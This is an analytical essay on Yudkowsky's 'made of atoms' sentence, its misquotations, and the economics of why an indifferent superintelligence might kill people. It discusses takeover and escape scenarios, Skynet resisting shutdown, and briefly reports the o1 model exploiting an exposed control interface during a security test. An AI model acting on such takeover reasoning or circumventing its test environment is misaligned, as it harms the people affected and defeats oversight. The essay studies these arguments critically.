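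The first commenter under the review rejected the literal claim but thought the idea worked "extremely well as a metaphor" for the AI of 2019. The commenter gave the example of YouTube's recommendation software, which had promoted conspiracy videos because the people who liked them watched for so long. Nobody had designed the software to benefit those viewers, but the commenter wrote that nobody was grinding people down for the iron in their blood either, "nor will that ever happen". In the second comment, Chivers thanked Aaronson for understanding so clearly what he had been trying to do, but did not respond to the point about iron.

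The comment shows how the sentence's meaning can change when it is quoted without its paragraph. The machine that Yudkowsky described in 2008 could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Recommendation software cannot do anything with a viewer's atoms, so someone who takes "the AI" to mean existing AI has to read the line as a metaphor or reject it. The metaphor is a reasonable description of systems that pursue a target without regard for the people involved, but that claim is different from Yudkowsky's and could be true even if no AI ever killed anybody.

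In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, a Spectator review of books by Chivers and Stuart Russell, Steven Poole (2019) describes an AI that makes paperclips until it has used "all the available atoms on Earth, including all the human beings". This combines Bostrom's paperclip machine with Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. The result is easy to remember but hard to take literally, since a human body is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen and contains very little of the metal a paperclip needs. Yudkowsky's version avoids this difficulty because it doesn't specify the "something else".

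A reviewer who had belonged to the Rationalist movement for years made a more useful complaint in *Book review*, posted on LessWrong. The reviewer praises Chivers for reading widely and writing only what he understood, but says he gives only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop one bad AI. Many leading Rationalists believe that the first AI past some threshold would gain a decisive lead over everyone else, a view the reviewer notes is controversial. Yudkowsky had stated the same assumption in the 2008 chapter with the word "unopposed". Chivers's careful popular book conveyed it so faintly that only readers who already knew the argument were likely to notice the gap.

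Singal thought the book was mainly about human reasoning. He wrote in January 2020 that a more boring version would have dealt only with whether AI will consume humanity. A journalist can interview only so many people about that question, he wrote, before having to wait a few decades for the answer. He was more interested in what Chivers had to say about bias, tolerance and the odd people drawn to odd questions.

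The paperback of 7 January 2021 reissued the earlier book as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (Chivers, 2021), a title borrowed from Douglas Adams instead of Yudkowsky. The subtitle changed from "Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World" to one about "the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future". The new title is less gloomy and, unlike the old one, makes clear who the book is about, though it is only a guess that the publisher had either advantage in mind. The description of the audiobook, which Chivers reads himself, still opens with the sentence about atoms.

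### Yudkowsky's own version in TIME

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He argued that people would have to get a superhuman AI right on the first critical try, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. He wrote that if the field had to meet even the engineering standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars, the authorities would shut it down the next day.

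He uses the sentence to explain what the failure would consist of. He says the most likely outcome is an AI that does not do what people want and does not care about them or about sentient life in general. Such caring could in principle be built into an AI, he says, but nobody knows how. Without it, people get an AI that "does not love you, nor does it hate you", and they are made of atoms it can use for something else. He puts the line in quotation marks but does not give its source.

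Apart from putting love first, Yudkowsky joined the two halves with "and" where the draft has "but". The logical content is the same, although "but" implies that the AI's lack of feelings about people is no comfort, while "and" simply presents two facts about the situation.

He also changed where the technology appears in the argument. In 2008, he described how an AI could use mail-order proteins to develop nanotechnology, and then wrote the sentence. In TIME, the sentence comes first. A little later, he explains that an AI need not stay inside computers, because laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that anyone can email to them, and an AI could use this to create artificial life or go straight to molecular manufacturing. This is a short version of the 2008 scenario, without the word "nanotechnology", but he now uses it to explain how software could affect the physical world.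 He doesn't tell readers that the remark about atoms depends on it.

In one respect the TIME version is more faithful than the sentence quoted alone, because it keeps the point about caring. In the 2008 paragraph, Yudkowsky wrote that people die unless the AI takes existing patterns such as people into account, and he wrote much the same in TIME immediately before the famous line. He then partly undid this by describing humanity as facing "an opposed superhuman intelligence" and asking readers to picture a "hostile" one. He had called the AI "unopposed" in 2008 because nobody could stop it, but calling it "opposed" to humanity fifteen years later made it sound like an enemy.

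Some readers came away with only the idea of AI as an enemy. *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a BusinessWorld column of 9 April 2023, quotes Yudkowsky's passage about an AI that does not care for people and the "total loss" that humanity would suffer, but replaces the sentence about atoms with an ellipsis. The columnist then says that Yudkowsky is describing an AI that builds artificial life forms, "in effect waging biological warfare on us". In Yudkowsky's article, artificial life is a way for an AI to get things done outside a computer. With the sentence about atoms cut, the column presents artificial life as a weapon, and people die because the AI attacks them rather than because it can use their atoms.

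The article reached a wide audience for a piece by someone little known outside the field. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing, and one compared the clip to the satirical film *Don't Look Up*. Another was much more worried about the proposal to enforce the halt with military strikes if necessary, even against nuclear powers. That policy was new and alarming, but forum readers already knew the sentence about atoms. They had argued about its claim for years, and did so again that spring under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us*.

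Forum writers could also play with the line, expecting readers to know it. *Epistle to the Successor* is a letter asking a future AI to spare humanity. It assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people but that "we are made out of atoms" it could put to another use. The letter changes "you" to "we" because it addresses the AI, which could choose to spare people. Aaronson had joked more gently in his review that a book about nerds might be called "The Normal People Do Not Hate You (Not All of Them, Anyway)".

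### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) set out the whole argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. They predict "AIs that will not hate us" but that will have strange, alien preferences and pursue them until people are extinct. As in the original sentence, the AI does not hate people, but the explanation of why they die now rests on efficiency and is more general than the use of their atoms.

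In *More Was Possible*, a critical review in the magazine Asterisk, the editor Clara Collier quotes their version of the argument from the fifth chapter. They write that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", so an AI would not happen to create one, just as people do not happen to make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones. The comparison with stones is much less vivid than the atoms, but unlike the old sentence, it explains why an AI's lack of interest in people would be enough to doom them. The Toyota Corolla example in the 2008 chapter uses the same reasoning.

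According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two answers recur in replies to hopeful readers: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them "even a small amount". The argument depends heavily on the second answer, because a superintelligence that cared about people slightly might spend a small part of its resources on keeping them alive.

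Several reviewers restored the mention of atoms. Collier calls the 2008 sentence "the memetic quote", meaning the one people repeat, and quotes it exactly as it appears in the draft. The LessWrong post *Book Review* says that the details are hard to predict but that the overall course, in which "the atoms all get used for something else", is much easier to predict. This version mentions neither the AI nor its feelings, presumably because regular readers of the forum already knew that part. The reviewer adds that the outcome is "highly overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would be enough to bring it about. If that is right, the argument would hold even if no AI ever wanted anyone's atoms.

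*Book review*, a post by a technical writer on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, is less careful. It says that an AI might not want to annihilate people but might "simply not find them interesting" and choose to repurpose their atoms. Finding people uninteresting is still an attitude toward them. The AI in the 2008 chapter might find people fascinating, study them closely, and still give their survival no weight. A one-page summary of the 2025 book has another variation, in which people die because they "happen to be in the way". In that version people are obstacles, and their matter has no special value to the AI.

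Watkins (2025), the most hostile reviewer, found the AI too human. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman on 28 October, he describes it as a being that "just wants to convert matter into infinite paperclips or the like". He says that however hard Yudkowsky tries to make such a being inhuman, it still wants to go on existing and to get as much as it can of what it values. He prefers the God of the philosopher Simone Weil, who withdraws from the universe to leave room for it. This is a literary judgement about how strange a mind ought to be. It does not refute Omohundro's earlier argument that an AI with almost any goal would want to go on existing. It also leaves out the harm to people, which is the reason anyone objects to the paperclips.

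### What happened to the words

The table lists the main dated versions in order. It leaves out accurate copies of the draft's wording, such as those in Barrat's book and Collier's review.

| The words | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Yudkowsky's draft: "made out of atoms which it can use for something else" | Hate denied first, then love; human matter as material | Nothing yet: the technology and the lack of regard for people are in the sentences before |
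| 2008, the printed chapter: "neither hates you, nor loves you" | The same, in the same paragraph | Only the rhythm of the draft |
| 2013, Barrat: "use our molecules for a purpose other than keeping us alive" | Hatred as unnecessary; human matter as material | Atoms; love, which he discusses separately; the technology |
| 2019, Chivers: "The AI Does Not Hate You" | The denial of hate | Love, atoms and any sign of danger |
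| 2019, Aaronson: "almost instantly as a byproduct" | Speed; the AI's different values | Atoms; the technology |
| 2019, Poole: "all the available atoms on Earth, including all the human beings" | Atoms; the AI's unlimited appetite | Love and hate; the open "something else", which becomes paperclips |
| March 2023, TIME: "does not love you, nor does it hate you" | Both denials, reversed; atoms; the lack of caring | The technology as a condition, since it comes later and for another purpose |
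| April 2023, BusinessWorld: "does not care for us nor for sentient life in general" | The lack of caring | Love, hate and atoms |
| 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares: "AIs that will not hate us" | The denial of hate; an alien goal | Love and atoms, in this sentence |
| 2025, Watkins: "convert matter into infinite paperclips" | Matter as material | Love, hate and people |

Most of these changes, such as reversing the order of love and hate or swapping "made of" and "made out of", don't affect the argument. People who repeated the sentence kept the denial of hatred more often than any other part, probably because it corrects a belief that many readers already hold. They kept the denial of love less often, although Yudkowsky had thought that expecting a kind machine was the same error as expecting a cruel one.

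The most serious change in later uses of the sentence was the loss of its original conditions. In 2008, it applied to an AI that had machinery to rearrange matter at will, faced nobody in a position to oppose it, and took no account of people. Later writers often kept the last condition in some form, as Aaronson and TIME did, but they almost always dropped the other two or treated them as a separate topic.

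A reader who imagines an AI building with mines and furnaces, as people do, will find the sentence silly, because iron ore contains more iron than blood and is far more plentiful. Aaronson's commenter reacted this way.

Leaving out the condition also makes a possibility sound like a forecast. In the chapter, the prediction that people die comes in the sentence before the famous line. When the line is quoted alone, it has to convey that prediction too, and readers naturally take "can" to mean "will".

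Collier's review suggests that something similar happened to the argument as a whole. She complains that the 2025 book gives only two sentences, in its introduction, to the idea that AI will go very quickly from below human ability to far above it, although in her view the authors' certainty depends on it. Yudkowsky replied to a draft of her essay that his arguments do not need a sudden leap. He is right that a slow AI could end up as powerful as a fast one. But the AI in the 2008 paragraph is so fast that people have lost before they can react, and a slower rise would give them time to notice it and rival AIs time to catch up. The 2025 book's title does include a condition, "if anyone builds it", but that requires only that a superintelligence exists. The machinery and the lack of opposition are no longer conditions, because the authors expect any superintelligence to gain both.

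### Whether to mention the Terminator

People usually quote the sentence to separate their worry from science fiction. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible believes that computer chips will disobey the laws of physics and spontaneously want to do unpleasant things to people. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who writes about AI risk, made a similar complaint on a podcast in March 2021. She thought stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work by making it sound ridiculous.

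The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who hosted her on the podcast, loves the films and was not persuaded. In April 2022, he defended the comparison in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022). He distinguishes the android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, who takes up most of the screen time, from Skynet, the military computer system that starts a nuclear war offscreen. He says that only Skynet is relevant to AI risk, and that it is a decent introduction to the subject.

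The plots of the first two Terminator films support Yglesias, since neither requires Skynet to hate people. In the first, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Yglesias points out that Skynet fights back because it could not achieve its goals if it were switched off.

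Yglesias was building on a forum post by a pseudonymous writer, skluug, who makes the argument more directly. skluug argues that people who say the real concern is nothing like *Terminator*, because real AI would not hate anyone, have misremembered the film. They may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program angrily compares humanity to a plague. Skynet kills people because they could stop it, and HAL in *2001* turns on the crew for the same reason after they discuss disconnecting him. Both are examples of instrumental convergence, so skluug thinks the films fairly illustrate what Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear.

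In skluug's view, people reject the comparison with *Terminator* mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. He or she considers this dishonest, because people should say whether AI risk resembles the film even if the resemblance is embarrassing. He or she also thinks it is unlikely to work, since someone who hears that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, and then that machines may kill everyone, will wonder what the difference is.

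Yglesias adds some practical reasons. Most people will not read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits to skimming himself, but many have seen the films. Researchers who dismiss the danger complain about the films, which he takes as a sign that they are good at making people worry. He also thinks the films get the politics right. In the second, the heroes blow up the company developing Skynet. In the third, this turns out only to have delayed Skynet, because a military that fears its rivals will not abandon such a weapon after one setback.

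In the discussion collected in *Followup on Terminator*, one person objected that many machine-learning engineers and technology policy experts were already sceptical, and that an idea that looks silly may lose them before they have considered the argument. Listeners might also conclude that anyone who brings up the film got the worry from it. Both are good points about particular audiences, since a line that helps with filmgoers could hurt the case with government officials. Neither Yglesias nor skluug cites a survey or an experiment on how people respond, and Yglesias says he is not sure whether it matters if the public understands the issue.

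The dispute shows that denying hatred does little to distinguish Yudkowsky's AI from Skynet. "The AI does not hate you" is also true of Skynet as the films describe it. Skynet may even count as an indifferent AI, since it kills people only to protect itself. It differs from the AI in Yudkowsky's chapter because it has no use for people's atoms and still has reason to fear people. In the second film, its operators can try to unplug it, and the survivors can fight a war that lasts for years. Yudkowsky's AI is already past the stage where people can threaten it, which is why he says in the same paragraph that it does not need robot armies.

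## Why leaving people alive would count as a cost

Yudkowsky gives an economic reason why an AI might kill people even if it had nothing to fear from them. A living person ties up matter that the AI could use for something else, so leaving that person alone has an opportunity cost, meaning the AI gives up whatever else it could have done with the matter. The full argument depends on five premises.

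1. The AI gives human survival no weight, for or against.
2. More matter or energy would serve its goal.
3. It can take the matter and energy in human bodies.
4. Taking them yields more than it costs.
5. Nothing else restrains it.

If all five premises are true, the AI takes people apart. Yudkowsky's sentence includes only some of them. His denial that the AI has feelings about people is weaker than the first premise. "Can use" covers the AI's ability to take the atoms, and "something else" implies a goal they would serve. He doesn't mention the resources needed to collect the atoms, or anything that might hold the AI back.

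The premises fit into one inequality. Let g be the AI's gain from the matter and energy in a person's body, and c the cost of getting them. Let w be the value the AI places on the person's survival, and r any further loss it would suffer by killing them, such as the loss of a useful worker. The AI kills the person for their matter if

g > c + w + r

For an indifferent AI with no other restraint, w and r are both zero, which leaves only g > c. Any gain larger than the cost is then enough, however small it is.

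### Caplan accepts the cost

In March 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan challenged people who feared one disaster but not others to explain why. Yudkowsky (2016) replied on the same blog with a list of statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. One statement was about a paperclip maximizer, for which "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips".

This argument is better than the 2006 sentence because it gives the AI a reason to use the atoms as well as the ability. It also makes the gain easy to estimate. An adult's body contains three or four grams of iron and a paperclip weighs about a gram, so an AI that makes paperclips only from iron would forgo about four by leaving one person alive. It would forgo more if it could also make them from carbon.

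Caplan answered that statement with one word, "Agree." He also agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. But he saw no reason to expect an AI to gain ability very quickly or get very far ahead of people. He thought Robin Hanson, another economist, had won a long argument with Yudkowsky about this, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), where "foom" means a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Caplan said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away.

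An economist can accept the opportunity cost without alarm, because almost everything has one. A homeowner would gain from having the neighbour's garden, but the neighbour, the police and the courts make it very hard to take. Caplan accepted that g is more than zero, but he expected c and r to stay large because he doubted that any AI would get far enough ahead to take what it wanted by force.

Caplan also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought dangerously un-nice AIs were plausible only because governments would build them on purpose. A reader named John pointed out that this conflicted with Caplan's acceptance of the statement about paperclips, which seemed to concede that people could build a deadly AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan could still say that a paperclip maximizer would be dangerous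 but that nobody is likely to build one, which was one of three possible positions Yudkowsky offered him in the comments.

Caplan underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *AI Bet!*, he reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm and estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise. He made a bet with Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI about how an AI would do on six of his exams by January 2029. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a new midterm in the autumn of 2023, where 50 was enough for an A. Driverless taxis were also carrying passengers in several American cities before his ten years were up. But exam results and taxis don't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on an AI, or a group of AIs, that nobody else can stop.

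By then the two men had made their own bet. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, Caplan wins even if an AI takes over most of the reachable universe, as long as there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky wrote in the terms that the wider universe is what he actually cares about, so his main fear doesn't depend on whether human bodies are worth taking.

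### What the AI would want

In his 2016 reply, Yudkowsky also explains why he expects an AI's makers to fail. He compares their task to launching a rocket, whose parts must withstand far more stress than a bridge's, and to sending a probe to Neptune, where nobody can retrieve it for repairs. Above all, he compares it to cryptography, because an AI with the wrong goals might search intelligently for flaws in its makers' safety measures.

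These are reasons to expect a misaligned AI but not necessarily an indifferent one, so they do not show that w is zero. Soares stated the stronger condition, indifference, on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

Another commenter on the blog, who also had a bet with Yudkowsky, argued that machines that people create and raise in a human world will not have utility functions, so it doesn't matter what a paperclip maximizer would do. This objection has some force against the idea of an AI with a single formula as its goal, but an AI can pursue something stubbornly without such a formula. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to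 break into a program and copy out a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the string.

The o1 model was persistent, but its goal was only to get one string. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it collected more computers once it had succeeded. The argument about atoms depends on an AI still having a use for more resources after that point.

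A reader of Caplan's reply gave each of Yudkowsky's four numbered statements even odds and multiplied them, which gave about 6 per cent. But Yudkowsky had presented the fourth as a consequence of the other three, and dropping it doubles the answer. The calculation also treats the statements as independent, when some of them are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI that got very far ahead of people could probably also collect their atoms with little effort.

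### Soares's answer

Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us* addresses why an AI that doesn't care about people would bother to kill them, which the sentence leaves open. He first argues that an AI could burn the biosphere, meaning everything alive on Earth, for its stored energy, just as animals eat plants and one another for theirs. The extra energy would let it think, design or launch space probes a little sooner. An earlier start would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps putting distant ones permanently out of reach.

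Moving from atoms to energy makes the argument less dependent on nanotechnology, since an ordinary power station can burn wood.

Soares then imagines a reader objecting that Earth has little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so the AI might as well mine asteroids. He replies that the AI would probably want the Sun too. It might take the Sun apart, or surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output. The biosphere, including people, would then freeze.

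The AI could leave a gap in the shell for Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion, which is the share of sunlight that falls on Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to spend $77 on something he doesn't want. The comparison is fair if the AI has no wish at all to keep people alive (w = 0). If it has even a slight wish to do so, the comparison supports the conclusion that it would leave the gap, because it would have to give up so little sunlight.

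Soares's next reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. In the inequality, this makes r negative, since killing people would protect the AI from a loss. The AI would then have a reason to kill people even if their bodies were worthless. One reader suggested that it could confiscate the computer chips instead.

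### Cows, horses and ants

The imagined reader in *But why would the AI kill us* then points out that people don't kill all the cows. Soares answers that this is partly because people can't yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful to them than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, he expects the number of cows could collapse. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and he says the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them.

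People kill enormous numbers of cows to use their bodies, and farmers breed more for that purpose. The comparison with cows therefore shows that a species can survive because its bodies are useful, which offers little comfort. Horses are a better comparison for people whose work an AI no longer needs. Once cars could do the work, horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and few owners got rid of a horse because they wanted its body.

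The same is true of people. Yudkowsky notes that a human runs on 100 watts. At that rate, an average-sized person takes about five weeks to use as much energy as their body contains. Over a lifetime, then, most of the energy an AI would give up by leaving people alive would go to their upkeep.

People might be able to earn that upkeep by working. Soares wrote his post partly in answer to *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023), which examines the common remark that an AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, says ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner charges.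 Killing the ants would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs. She concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to people.

If Grace is right, r stays above zero as long as people can do something useful for less than it would cost the AI to do it another way. Soares replies that this ends when the AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably do everything people do eventually, but doubts that this has to happen when they become very powerful.

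David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to expect trade to survive even a huge difference in ability. Under the law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make its hot dogs and buns alone and the other needs 50. By specialising and trading, they get the same food in 25 and 45 hours. He points out that the calculation assumes both countries go on existing. It does not follow from Ricardo's law that people would produce more with their sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce with it. If they wouldn't, the AI would do better to take the sunlight than to buy anything from them.

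The law might also protect people. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi describes a world in which AIs can own property. People no longer own the AIs, but they can own land and companies, including the companies that make AIs. An AI with its own property might not want to rob people, because that could weaken the rules that protect it. This would make r more than zero even if human work were worthless. But this protection depends on the AIs needing the same rules that protect people, and AIs that could enforce agreements among themselves might leave people out.

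### The reply that an AI could harvest both

Brian, a reader of Caplan's reply, objected that an AI could make more paperclips out of human atoms but would get more atoms and energy by harvesting dark matter. (As far as physicists know, dark matter isn't made of atoms, but his objection doesn't depend on that.) Another reader cited Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks that "supersmart AIs will be mostly interested in other supersmart AIs". The reader added that an indifferent AI might just as well ignore people and move into space, where it would have more room for its projects.

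More matter is certainly available elsewhere. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun, only eight light-minutes away, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that the Sun's greater supply of energy would not protect people from an indifferent AI. The AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and it would gain from harvesting the biosphere as long as the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract. This argument is correct as far as it goes.

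The reply depends on the AI's goal having no limit. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of energy would start with the richest and cheapest sources and might have enough long before it got to people. Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect such a limited goal. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn without any emotion, and a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would be no simpler to build. An AI designed to be lazy might also build a hard-working one to serve it, because that would take the least effort.

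The commercial argument is good, since companies do want AIs that can solve very hard problems. But Stockfish stops when the game is over, and a company could want an AI to work extremely hard on a task that ends. Yudkowsky's most persuasive reason is that training might leave an AI with a hundred different goals, and that probably at least one of them would have no limit, which is enough for his argument. But if an AI can pick up a hundred goals by accident, one of them might concern people, and then w is no longer zero. Yudkowsky could answer that a goal concerning people need not be a wish to keep them alive and well.

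The reply also holds only if harvesting people would use very little of the AI's resources, including its machines' time. Suppose an AI has 1,000 machines that dig up rock and build copies of themselves, doubling in number every month. If it sends 100 of them to collect living things for a month, it will end the month with 1,900 machines instead of 2,000, and it will stay 5 per cent behind as they keep doubling. If it waits until it has a billion machines, sending 100 would barely slow its growth. Opportunity cost therefore works in people's favour at first, because a machine collecting human bodies could be doing something more valuable.

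An AI that made this calculation would leave human bodies until late. Bostrom implied the opposite when he called their atoms "conveniently located". But with no limit to its goal, the AI would eventually use them too. Soares could say that the delay makes little difference, though it would matter a great deal to the people alive in the meantime.

### How much there is to take

The total mass of human bodies is easy to estimate. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, use an average of 50 kilograms per person, children included, which comes to 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms for 8 billion people. *The weight of the world* puts adults alone at 376 million tonnes in 2022, or 3.8 × 10¹¹ kilograms. *The weight of nations* gave an earlier estimate of 287 million tonnes for adults. Rounded up generously, the total for everyone is 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, about the mass of a cube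 of water 800 metres on a side.

Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so human bodies make up about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the planet, or one part in twelve trillion. If an AI took a century to dismantle Earth at a steady rate, it would use up the matter in everyone's bodies in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, but warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. The energy from burning can be estimated from the mass of living things on land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that they contain 470 billion tonnes of carbon and that their dry mass is twice that, or 940 billion tonnes. The ocean covers 71 per cent of Earth's surface, which leaves about 148 million square kilometres of land, so each square metre of land has about 6.4 kilograms of dry living matter.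 Dry plant matter releases roughly 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so burning the living matter on a square metre of land would release about 120 megajoules.

Freethink's *"Stopping climate change" is the wrong goal* puts the sunlight reaching Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, of which Earth reflects 30 per cent and absorbs about 122,000 terawatts. The absorbed sunlight averages about 21 megajoules per square metre per day over the whole surface. The stock on land therefore equals nearly six days of sunlight. Since the air absorbs some of the light, a collector on the ground would need about a week to match it.

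Soares's recollection was accurate. If the AI wanted electricity, and its solar panels converted a fifth of the light while its power stations converted a third of the heat, the equivalent would be about twelve days of sunlight. But his figure applies only to land. The sea has about 6 billion tonnes of living carbon spread over more than twice the area, and burning it would release less energy per square metre than an hour of sunlight provides.

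A solar panel would collect about fifty times as much energy every year as the AI could get by burning the living matter on the same spot once, so burning it would gain the AI about a week's worth of solar energy. How much that would matter depends on how much energy the AI can already collect. Burning all the living matter on land would release about 1.8 × 10²² joules, or roughly thirty years of humanity's present energy use. That would be a large gain for an AI that still relied on ordinary power stations, but an AI with a Dyson sphere would collect as much from the Sun in about 50 millionths of a second.

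Human bodies hardly matter in either case. Bar-On and colleagues put the carbon in all people at 0.06 billion tonnes, about one part in 8,000 of the living carbon on land. It contains about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in twenty seconds. If an AI burned the biosphere, nearly all of the fuel would be trees and other plants, and people would lose their food even if the AI didn't burn human bodies.

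These small numbers don't refute Soares, because he is arguing about an AI for which w and r are exactly zero. Such an AI would take a gain of one part in twelve trillion if getting it used up less than that. The numbers also leave out what people need to stay alive. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the AI will most likely consume the whole Earth. To spare people, an AI with that plan would have to give up the planet or find them somewhere else to live, and it would lose far more by doing either than it could gain from their bodies.

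But the argument about atoms depends heavily on those zeros. If the AI valued the survival of all humanity at just one ten-billionth of what it could get from Earth's matter, that would still be more than a thousand times the value of the matter in everyone's bodies. The AI would then have no reason to take anyone apart for their atoms.

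## Which cause of death the sentence names

An AI would gain far more by taking over Earth's land and sunlight than by using human bodies as material, which is the cause of death Yudkowsky named. A reader can therefore accept that an indifferent AI would kill everyone and still think he named the wrong cause. There are two other main candidates, and a simple test distinguishes the three.

- Use of bodies as material: people die because the AI takes their own matter or chemical energy. They would survive if their bodies contained nothing it could use.
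- Loss of habitat: people die because the AI uses up or ruins the air, water, food, climate or sunlight they need. They would survive in a sealed shelter with its own supplies, if the AI left the shelter alone.
- Removal of a threat: the AI kills people because they might resist it or build a rival AI. They would survive if they could do it no harm.

The inequality g > c + w + r covers the first cause, and also the third if r is negative. It leaves out the second, because g includes only what is in a person's body. If g included the land that supports a person, it would be much larger. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. In less than half an hour, solar panels on that land, converting a fifth of the light, would produce as much electricity as a power station could by burning the person, and they would keep producing electricity for decades.

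The AI's reason for acting can also differ from what kills people. European settlers in the Americas wanted land, but epidemics probably killed more Native Americans than the settlers did. Yudkowsky mentions this history in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he says that Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". Just before that, he describes horses being sent to glue factories once people had cars. The horses were killed for their bodies, whereas the settlers wanted land, not anyone's body. Yudkowsky is answering people who expect trade to protect humanity, and both examples serve that purpose equally well, so the difference matters only when asking how people would die.

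### Solar panels, heat, disease and dust

In the first scenario of *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, machines displace farming without having to seize the land. Robots gain legal rights, take over almost all paid work and become the main consumers. In more and more regions, farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Pollution that is harmless to machines also gets worse. People have too little money or political power to stop this, and most of the remaining population starves within a few years of the end of farming.

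In this scenario, most people die from loss of habitat. Opportunity cost works through ordinary land prices, and the buyer of a field doesn't need to want anyone dead or have any use for the bodies. A few people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Those deaths come from the removal of a threat, or at least a nuisance, so one catastrophe can involve more than one cause of death.

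Yudkowsky and Soares combine several causes of death in the 2025 book's story about an AI called Sable. According to a review in The Spectator, Sable escapes from a data centre with 200,000 chips and eventually builds factories for tiny machines. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies.

Here the AI uses up the sunlight but ruins the climate only as a side effect, since the heat is waste that it would presumably get rid of if it could. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, they would be using about 600 times as much energy as people do today, and Earth would eventually warm by roughly 7 °C even without feedbacks. Generating capacity that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every hour would reach that level in less than ten hours. Boiling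 the oceans would take vastly more heat, and people would be dead well before it happened. Crops would fail first, and a few hours at 35 °C and 100% humidity can kill a healthy person.

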